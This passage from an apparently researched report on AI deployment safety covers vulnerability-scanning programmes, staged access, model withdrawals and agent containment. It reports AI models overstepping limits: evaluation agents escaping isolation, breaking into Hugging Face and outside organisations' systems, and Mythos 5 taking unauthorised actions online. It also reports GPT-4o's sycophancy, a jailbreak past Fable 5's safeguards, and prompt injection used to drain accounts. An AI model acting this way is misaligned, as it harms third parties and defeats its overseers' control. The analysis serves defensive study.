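The October figures are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scans had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 fixes, or about 7 per cent of the flaws. That percentage is uncertain because, as ETV Bharat notes, the partners' figures come from only 33 reports and organisations classified their findings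 in different ways.

The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record on 2 November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since early September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

Dividing 217 by 37,966 makes the programme look worse than it was, because most of those findings were unconfirmed and had never been sent to maintainers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), maintainers had received 4,866 reports that they had not fixed and 217 that they had, a fix rate of about 4 per cent. Even this is probably too low, because the record appears to cover only Anthropic's own scans of open-source code. Mozilla alone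 made more than 217 fixes, and Garrity himself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic.

Some of the reports were also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 and decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as minor and had yet to judge the other nine. Checking takes time whether or not the flaw is real, and Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It has since offered maintainers a tool that lets them request scans and sort the results themselves. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic but moves the work to people who were already short of time. Anthropic has also offered $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

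Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which Garrity takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But one would also expect a low number if staged access had kept the model from attackers and defenders had fixed the worst flaws first.

Each fix that defenders publish during their head start also shows attackers where to look, so anyone slow to install it may be in more danger than before. In October, an Anthropic researcher reported a Linux flaw that could let an attacker take over a server remotely, and Claude wrote a working attack to prove it. The Linux developers published a fix in the middle of the month. According to Hackaday, two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October, and someone already seemed to be scanning the internet for affected machines. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google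 has found at least one attack operation that turns newly released fixes into working attacks without human help.

### Objections to choosing the first users

Selecting a few organisations gives them an advantage over everyone else. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that a security firm with access might build products its competitors cannot match. The companies that choose who gets access also want to sell their models. Shevlane replied to an earlier version of this objection that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubted that open release would spread power more evenly, because a person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no say over how others do. The already powerful may benefit most, since an employee, for example, cannot put the boss under AI surveillance.

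This is a good reply to those who want every model to be open, but it does not justify giving one security firm a model before another. Anthropic's October tiers help somewhat, because organisations can now apply under published criteria. The US government takes part in the review for the highest tier, so Anthropic no longer decides alone, though this may not reassure a power company in another country.

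Early users may also be a poor guide to everyone else. A bank's security team will learn little about how a model affects a lonely teenager. Early users may hesitate, too, to criticise a developer that can take their access away. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early recipients, so that they would test a wider range of uses and not fear losing access. But researchers at Amazon, one of Glasswing's first partners, did report a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and their report led to the model's temporary suspension in June. An unrepresentative group is the right one for repairing software, since only the people who maintain the code can fix it. Learning how a model affects ordinary users also requires a gradual rollout.

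The most serious difficulty is that rivals may release a similar model sooner. Restraint spread a little in 2019, when Grover's developers also released their text generator in steps, but no agreement required others to do the same. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Supporters of staged access can answer that this makes the head start more valuable, because defenders will face such models whatever Anthropic does. But the time defenders have to make fixes then depends on the fastest rival, and it may be too short.

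Giving more defenders access would speed up the work but make the model harder to guard. Solaiman warned that approved users can share their credentials or screens with others. Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

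## How quickly can a hosted model be patched or withdrawn?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually restrict or remove it within hours of deciding to. OpenAI changed the instructions given to a faulty version of GPT-4o on the same day it recognised the problem, and Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 less than five hours after a government order. Recognising a fault and agreeing on how serious it is can take much longer. These delays matter because canaries and staged access both let some faults reach the public.

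### What a developer can change

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity practice to list the ways a developer can respond when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. Some apply only to particular users, such as blocking an account or IP address, or cutting off everyone except users on an approved list. If the list exists beforehand, a hospital, for example, can keep using the model after the general public loses access.

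Frequency limits restrict how many prompts a user can send, how often the model can call other software, or how many people and applications can use it. They slow down harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation, but don't make any single answer safer. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which lets AI agents run without constant interruption. A political group then uses agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved.

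A developer can also limit what the model can do by filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the stretch of conversation the model takes into account, or stopping customers from training their own variants. A filter is a patch, because it works alongside the model and leaves it unchanged. Retraining takes longer, because engineers have to check that the repair works and has not caused new faults. It may also achieve less than it seems to. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the capability.

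A developer can limit a model's use by forbidding high-stakes applications, cutting off its access to tools such as a web browser, or replacing it with narrower versions for particular jobs. To enforce a ban on a use, the developer has to know who its customers are and what they do. As a last resort, the developer can shut the model down. It can take the model off the market, cut power to the machines that run it, destroy the model, or keep it offline until independent reviewers approve its return.

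This scheme has no separate category for rollback. O'Brien and colleagues treat the previous model mainly as a fallback for customers while the developer repairs the current one. They note that the previous model may have the same fault, in which case the developer has to withdraw both.

### Detecting, deciding and executing

Users remain exposed to a fault until the developer detects it, decides on a response and carries out that response. O'Brien and colleagues propose a four-part process that should shorten all three delays.

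In preparation, before any incident, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, decides who may order which correction, and agrees on fallbacks with customers. It also reviews its contracts, because a promise of minimum uptime can push a company into restoring a dangerous model. In monitoring, the developer gathers evidence from tests, users, outside researchers and the press, and passes serious cases to people who can act on them. In execution, it alerts the authorities, judges the severity, contains the harm, fixes the cause and moves critical customers to their fallbacks. In recovery, it tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, decides whether to restore the model, and investigates why earlier checks missed the fault.

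Automation can remove most of the delay in deciding. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen has to act before the text reaches the user, which leaves no time for staff to discuss it. But automatic rules cover only the failures somebody foresaw, and a rule that triggers too easily either withdraws the model needlessly or leads staff to ignore alarms. O'Brien and colleagues suggest low thresholds for mild responses, such as filtering, and high thresholds for shutdown.

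All other cases need a person to decide, and that person may be unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker on the production line can stop it. Sharing the power to stop partly meets Perrow's demand for simultaneous central and local control, because the people closest to an unusual interaction can trigger a response that takes effect everywhere.

Another of their invented scenarios describes a good response. At one in the morning, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to many requests. The share of answers that customers mark as unsatisfactory passes 3 per cent, which automatically suspends the service for all but a few essential users. By five, the night team has concluded that something is tampering with requests, and its leader shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive. The plan works because customers can see that the answers are wrong.

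### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, excessively eager to please. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This fault was harder to detect because users in OpenAI's trial liked the faulty version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually full postmortem of the update.

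The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment, but if it is right, the fault came from the kind of unplanned interaction that Perrow described.

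The combined update then passed OpenAI's checks. Offline tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talk to each new model before launch, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

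OpenAI gives dates but few times of day, so the intervals below are approximate.

| Event | Date in April 2025 | Time since the rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout begins | Thursday 24 | 0 |
| Rollout ends | Friday 25 | 1 day |
| OpenAI recognises the problem | Sunday 27 | 3 days |
| OpenAI changes the system prompt | Late on Sunday 27 | Between 3 and 4 days |
| Rollback begins | Monday 28 | 4 days |
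| Rollback ends, about 24 hours later | Tuesday 29 | 5 days |

OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem, or two counting from the end of the rollout. It decided within hours to patch the system prompt, and the patch itself was quick because a system prompt is only text. OpenAI reports that the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but it published no measurement. The full rollback began within about a day of OpenAI recognising the problem. It took another day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid the new faults that rollbacks can introduce.

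Even an instant rollback on Sunday night would have spared users less than two of the five days. Faster detection would have helped more, but a limit on unsatisfactory answers, like the one in the invented scenario, might never have been reached, because some users were presumably giving the wrong answers a thumbs-up.

Testers gave the earliest warning before the launch, so OpenAI lost that time in deciding what to do rather than in detecting the problem. It has since promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only an impression and the measurements look good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

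### The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026

Within two days of Fable 5's public release on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject, and that they urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

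On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave it 90 minutes, without explaining the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, timed the loss of access with a program that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. It stopped answering him at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order. The technical work may have taken much less time, since Anthropic's leaders were still arguing with officials for part of that day. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* says the models disappeared within an hour and a half, which Willison's log contradicts.

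Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

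#### The dispute over the reasons

Officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg's journalists, who also saw the letter, found that he cited the relevant laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*).

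Officials also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the fault or paused access, instead of dismissing the fault as isolated. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who criticised the company more bluntly. White House officials described the controls as a last resort (Fortune, 2026). Trust was already low. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and it had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

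Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model for each one would halt new releases across the industry.

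Anthropic later tested the first claim, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement left out. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These were the company's own tests of its own product, though they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

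On the published evidence, the jailbreak added little danger. The complaint about Anthropic's conduct is harder to dismiss. When a developer and outside researchers disagree about a new jailbreak, a short pause does fairly little harm if customers can use an older model in the meantime. But if a company paused for every report, anyone with a minor jailbreak could take its product offline.

#### The return, and what customers lost

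The suspension lasted 19 days. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) attributes this figure to government researchers, but Anthropic says only that the researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

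The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no rate for these false positives, so outsiders cannot tell how much less useful the patch made the model. It is also unclear how long such a patch takes to build, because negotiations took up some of the 19 days.

Much of the delay came from disagreement about severity. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. If governments accept such a scale before the next dispute, it could shorten the argument, but it will not help much when the two sides disagree about the facts behind the scores.

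Customers lost only the newest models. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, on 12 June but kept the other Claude models. Programs that called Fable 5 directly received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, as Willison's log shows, and would have stopped working unless their makers had prepared them to switch. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies that switched might have to validate the substitute and check what they had promised their own customers. It singled out systems that automatically adopt the latest model, because their owners might not know that these systems depended on Fable 5. NDTV thought Indian IT firms were especially exposed because they build services for foreign clients on American models.

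None of these accounts measures the losses, which were probably modest because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Withdrawing a model causes greater losses as more services come to depend on it.

### Earlier withdrawals

Companies withdrew two older systems about as quickly. Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that had begun producing toxic messages, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made up false statements, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues say that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model once it is part of many applications.

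Tay and Galactica failed in ways that anyone could see, whereas OpenAI needed three days to recognise that GPT-4o's popular answers were a problem. In all of these cases, somebody noticed quickly. Known withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about faults that take months to appear, where detection would account for nearly all of the response time.

### How selective a withdrawal can be

A developer can withdraw a model only as selectively as its existing controls allow. The US order did not apply to Americans using Fable 5 in the United States, but Anthropic could not tell which users they were. It could control access to each model separately, so Opus 4.8 stayed online. It could also identify organisations it had already vetted, so it could restore Mythos 5 to a government-approved group five days before Fable 5 came back for everyone.

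Whether a control is useful depends on whom the order covers. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. IP addresses were good enough for that because they show roughly where a user is. They would not have been enough to comply with Lutnick's order, which also covered a French engineer working in California.

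Anthropic could have collected proof of nationality in advance, but hundreds of millions of people would have had to hand over identity documents in case of an order that no US government had ever issued. Other preparations would be easier and cover more kinds of incident. For example, a developer with a list of hospitals and emergency services could keep them connected during a safety fault, if the model was still safe enough for them to use. Such a list won't always help, though. In a third scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers leaving its approved customers connected, but shuts the model down for all of them because it decides that attackers could break into their accounts.

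### Who can compel a withdrawal

Developers usually decide for themselves whether to withdraw a model, and they have reasons to delay. O'Brien and colleagues list lost revenue, damaged reputation, possible legal claims and the fear of losing customers to a less careful competitor. They suggest that regulation or shared industry standards could offset these pressures. The companies that supply the computing power also have some leverage over a shutdown.

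In the Fable 5 case, the US Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before, and other specialists doubted that it applied. The export regulations do not control remote access, and people who use a hosted model send it requests remotely without receiving a copy. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". The doubts did not slow the withdrawal, because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties and Anthropic complied the same evening.

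Governments can also restrict a release without a formal order. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the coming release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said that this process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

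The European Union has a more explicit power. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model where necessary and appropriate. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making the request, it may open a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer its own remedy. The dialogue is fairer to the company than a 90-minute ultimatum but slower in an emergency. Because the power concerns the EU market, a developer could probably comply by blocking users in the EU.

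### What a rollback leaves in place

OpenAI acknowledged in its postmortem that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. If someone left a job or broke with a relative because of encouragement from the April version of GPT-4o, the rollback did not reverse that. A developer can warn the people affected only if it still has records of who received which answers. Anthropic keeps data on Fable 5 users for 30 days and could also use it for such warnings, with some loss of privacy.

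Disclosed information is even harder to take back. O'Brien and colleagues consider a user who has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model. Disabling the account may contain the harm at first, but not once the user has circulated the design. After that, tighter access can only stop other people from obtaining more designs from the model. The same applies to private data a model has revealed and to working attack code it has written.

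When an agent has deleted a database or paid a fraudulent invoice, any remedy has to come from the systems in which it acted.

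## How can the failure of an AI agent be kept from spreading?

Engineers can make an agent's mistakes easier to contain by designing the systems around the agent to limit what it can reach or to make its actions reversible.

### How agents tighten coupling

An AI agent might read a company's email, look things up on the web and pay invoices. When an employee did this work, she was the only link between the mailbox and the bank account, and she might have questioned an odd invoice. The agent passes the invoice straight to the payment system, so two services that used to fail separately can now fail together.

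Speed, which Maas had already singled out, removes most of the time left to stop a failure from spreading. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares markets of AI agents with high-speed share trading. Researchers largely blame the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse, on automated trading programs reacting to one another.

An agent holds the passwords and access tokens for its user's accounts, so anyone who can mislead the agent can use them. One way to mislead an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to drain its user's bank account.

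The user sees little of what an agent does. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *GoEX* that an assistant may query a database, browse the web and sort notifications before it sends an email, and that the user may see only the email. Perrow counted this kind of indirect information among the signs of interactive complexity.

### What each measure cuts

Minimal permissions remove links through which a failure could spread. An agent that can read email but not send it cannot leak anything by email, however badly it behaves. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, sets permissions by the task's scope, the type of operation and its possible side effects, and blocks an action when the agent's authority is unclear. Working out which permissions a task needs is the hard part. Patil and colleagues note that a language model could draw up a list of permissions for any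 task, but a list prepared by hand gives stronger guarantees.

Giving an agent its own account lets an administrator cancel its access without locking out its user. Running the agent's code in a separate environment, such as a container (a sealed-off workspace on a computer), keeps that code away from other files and programs. If the network blocks every address except approved ones, data can leave and hostile instructions can arrive only through those addresses.

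Rate limits reduce the damage a fast-acting agent can do before someone stops it. If an agent can make r payments an hour of at most m each, and T hours pass before someone stops it, the loss cannot exceed r × m × T. At ten payments an hour of up to £100 each, three hours of errors cost at most £3,000. An agent that makes a payment every second would make 10,800 payments in that time. The limit has to apply to the whole account, because a hundred agents with separate limits could lose £300,000.

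Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated overseers immediately freeze a malfunctioning agent or hold a suspicious transaction, and pass only new, complex or high-stakes cases to people.

Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which are separate interfaces for agents to use online services. If a worm (here, malicious text that spreads from agent to agent) appeared, a service could close its agent channel and keep serving people. But an agent that can use an ordinary website may ignore the channel. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest attracting agents to it with looser rate limits, though this would weaken another safeguard.

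Dividing a system into independent cells limits how many people one failure can reach. A company with 20,000 customers might divide them into 20 cells of 1,000, each with its own servers, credentials and agents. An agent that corrupts its cell's database then harms at most those 1,000 customers. This doesn't work if one administrator's account can access every cell, and it doesn't protect against a fault in a model that all the cells use.

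Requiring confirmation lets a person stop an irreversible action before the agent takes it. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them irreversible. If each approval takes 30 seconds, approving all 200 takes 100 minutes a day, while approving only the four takes two minutes. Chan and colleagues caution that people may ignore warnings that come too often, so asking about all 200 could give less protection than asking about the four.

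### Counting the links

Suppose an agent has five tools: a web browser, an email account, a calendar, a customer database and a payment system. What it reads through one tool can affect what it does with any of the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 directed pairs. The pairs are directed because a web page triggering a payment is a different failure from a payment record ending up on the web. With n tools there are n(n − 1) pairs, so adding a sixth tool adds ten.

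If one agent instead has the browser, email and calendar, and another has the database and payment system, with no connection between them, the first has 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs of tools and the second has 2 × 1 = 2. The split leaves 8 of the original 20 pairs and removes, among others, the path from a web page to a payment.

A shared log can restore that path. If both agents can read and write the same log, the first may copy a line from a hostile web page into it, and the second may read that line and make a payment. All 12 lost pairs return, each with the log as an extra step. If the first agent can only write to the log and the second can only read it, six pairs return, including the path from web page to payment. If both agents can write to the log but only people can read it, no pairs return unless someone carelessly acts on what they read.

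Sharing a credential undoes the split more directly. If the first agent's password also opens the database and the payment system, that agent again has five tools and 20 pairs, even if the engineers still think of the system as split.

The number of pairs is only a rough guide to danger. Grouping the browser with the payment system would also leave 8 pairs, but one of them would be the path the split was supposed to remove.

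### Undoing what an agent has done

Even a well-confined agent can misuse the access it has. GoEX, software built by Patil and colleagues, carries out a language model's actions and lets the user judge the results afterwards. Patil and colleagues argue that checking a result is often easier than checking the code that will produce it. Acting before the user has checked is reasonable only if the user can undo the action or knows that the possible damage is limited, and GoEX is designed to ensure one or the other.

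When the action is a request to an online service, such as posting a message on Slack, GoEX checks a table for an action that reverses it. If the table has no entry, the language model proposes a reversal, and GoEX records whether it worked. The proposal may therefore be wrong the first time the agent takes a new kind of action. A developer who cannot accept that risk can fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to the actions listed there.

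GoEX offers two ways to undo an agent's change to a database. It can leave the change uncommitted until the user accepts or cancels it, which guarantees that the change can be undone but may keep other users waiting. Or it can make the change at once and rely on the model to write a command that reverses it. GoEX can test that command on a small mock database, but the model writes the mock database too, so one misunderstanding could make both wrong. For files, GoEX can keep earlier versions, within a single folder that the agent is not allowed to leave.

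GoEX limits access when an action can't be undone. It stores credentials on the user's device, releases only those for the service that the request mentions, and runs the action in a container. Patil and colleagues suggest that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account. Their first version chose which credentials to release by matching words in the request, so asking it to email a colleague about the bank might also release the bank's credentials. They published working software but no measurements of how often its undo succeeds.

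Neither GoEX nor a model rollback can recall a leaked secret or an email sent more than a few moments ago, and nobody can undo an injury caused by a robot. Many other actions are only partly reversible. An assistant can restore a deleted email if it kept a copy, but deleting a Slack message does not make people forget it. Chan and colleagues expect some resistance when another company has to reverse the action, because merchants cannot easily predict demand if customers' agents keep reversing orders.

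Easy reversal may also make people careless, because developers and users have less reason to watch an agent if someone else pays to repair the damage. Chan and colleagues call this moral hazard. They suggest offering rollbacks as a kind of insurance, with users paying premiums or a share of the cost.

### Separating agent markets from the human economy

Reversal is even harder when agents trade with one another, because other agents may act on a transaction before anyone cancels it. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask how separate a market of trading agents should be from the human economy. They call the openness of the boundary between the two its permeability. In a fully permeable market, agents take part in the existing economy, and a crash among them can spread to everyone else. A fully sealed market would contain the crash but would be useless, because nothing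 of value could leave it.

They look for a middle course, in which agents might trade in their own currency while people oversee its exchange for ordinary money. Trouble among the agents could then spread to the wider economy only through a few supervised points. Perrow's monitored links between units follow the same idea.

Nobody has tried this at scale, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a serious obstacle to their proposal. They expect a highly permeable market to emerge by default, because no single company controls how permeable the whole market is, and a company that isolates its agents may lose business to one that does not.

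Shared infrastructure can also give failures new ways to spread. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally brought the site down worldwide, because other networks accepted the routing information it sent out. Chan and colleagues use the case to warn that a weak standard for agents would be hard to replace once everyone relied on it.

### Tests that reached outside systems in 2026

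In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate during a cybersecurity evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but an internal service for installing software reconnected them, much as the shared log did in the example above. Among 1,200 agents, one such service opens about 1.4 million sender-receiver pairs.

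According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognize the significance of this. The company rebuilt the shared service and resumed the evaluation, and by 8 July the agents were online again. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

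OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation, meant to prevent one compromised service from giving access by itself to the internet or other internal networks. It also monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

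OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models accessed several hundred rows of one organisation's data, and in another incident harmful software from the test ran on 15 outside machines. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the unauthorised access.

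The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and neither had checked carefully enough. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it began the review. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic later resumed testing with changes to containment and monitoring and new rules for outside testers, and it assigned 150 product engineers mainly to security. Both companies also paused some training (Nolan, 2026).

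US Representative Casar's office complains in a letter that Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The numbers support the complaint. Only six of 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, so a random check of 500 transcripts would have had only a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. Trying to open an outside website from one of the misconfigured machines would have exposed the fault immediately.

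OpenAI's case is less simple, because the company had tested its isolation. It still overestimated how well the barrier would hold against its newest models, and its agents got through using flaws that nobody had known about. A single check before the first run is therefore not enough when models keep improving, and OpenAI now plans to use its own models to test the barriers continuously.

All this harm happened before any release, so neither a canary nor a list of approved users could have prevented it. To measure what the models could do, both companies had also switched off many of the safeguards that protect their public products. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. A test without those safeguards depends heavily on its isolation.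 Developers cannot safely rely on knowing the model's character in advance, since Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Better network barriers would have helped only if the institute had also limited what the model could reach.

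### What isolation costs

Patil and colleagues observe that an agent with no credentials is safe but loses much of its usefulness. A container also doesn't suit a user who wants the agent to change settings on the computer itself. In the worked example, neither agent can both look up a supplier on the web and pay the invoice, so a person has to pass the result from one to the other. OpenAI also reports that the new controls have caused significant costs and delays to its research, and Anthropic notes that cutting off the internet makes an evaluation less realistic.

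The argument for accepting these losses is that they are fairly predictable, and an operator can restore a link once there is evidence that it is safe. The damage from a spreading failure has no such limit, and much of it may fall on people who never chose to use the agent. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI isolated its test. The argument is strongest for irreversible actions and for new models whose abilities nobody has yet measured. It is much weaker for an assistant that edits a document with saved versions, where undoing a mistake takes seconds and strict isolation would mostly slow the work.

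## Can rollouts, rollbacks and monitoring cause failures of their own?

Safeguards are parts of the system, and they can fail or interact badly with other parts. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that the usual precautions add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues describe an earlier case at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

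The same could happen in AI deployment. A gradual rollout needs software that divides the traffic and compares the groups, a rollback needs a stored version and a way to switch to it, and monitoring needs a program on every machine.

### Hidden links between backups

Engineers often make a system safer through redundancy, which means having more than one part that can do the same job. As with Brooker's two machines, the benefit depends on the parts failing independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that regulators accept failure rates far too low to measure in a laboratory by relying on calculations that assume independence. That assumption can be wrong, as it was for the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance computer shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup ran the same software and shut down for the same reason.

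The political scientist Scott Sagan developed this objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his aircraft example, in which 40 per cent of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. If each engine fails with a small probability p, a plane with one engine loses all power with probability p. With two engines the probability is about 2 × 0.4p = 0.8p, because either engine's failure can destroy the other. With three it is about 1.2p, which is higher than with one engine. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

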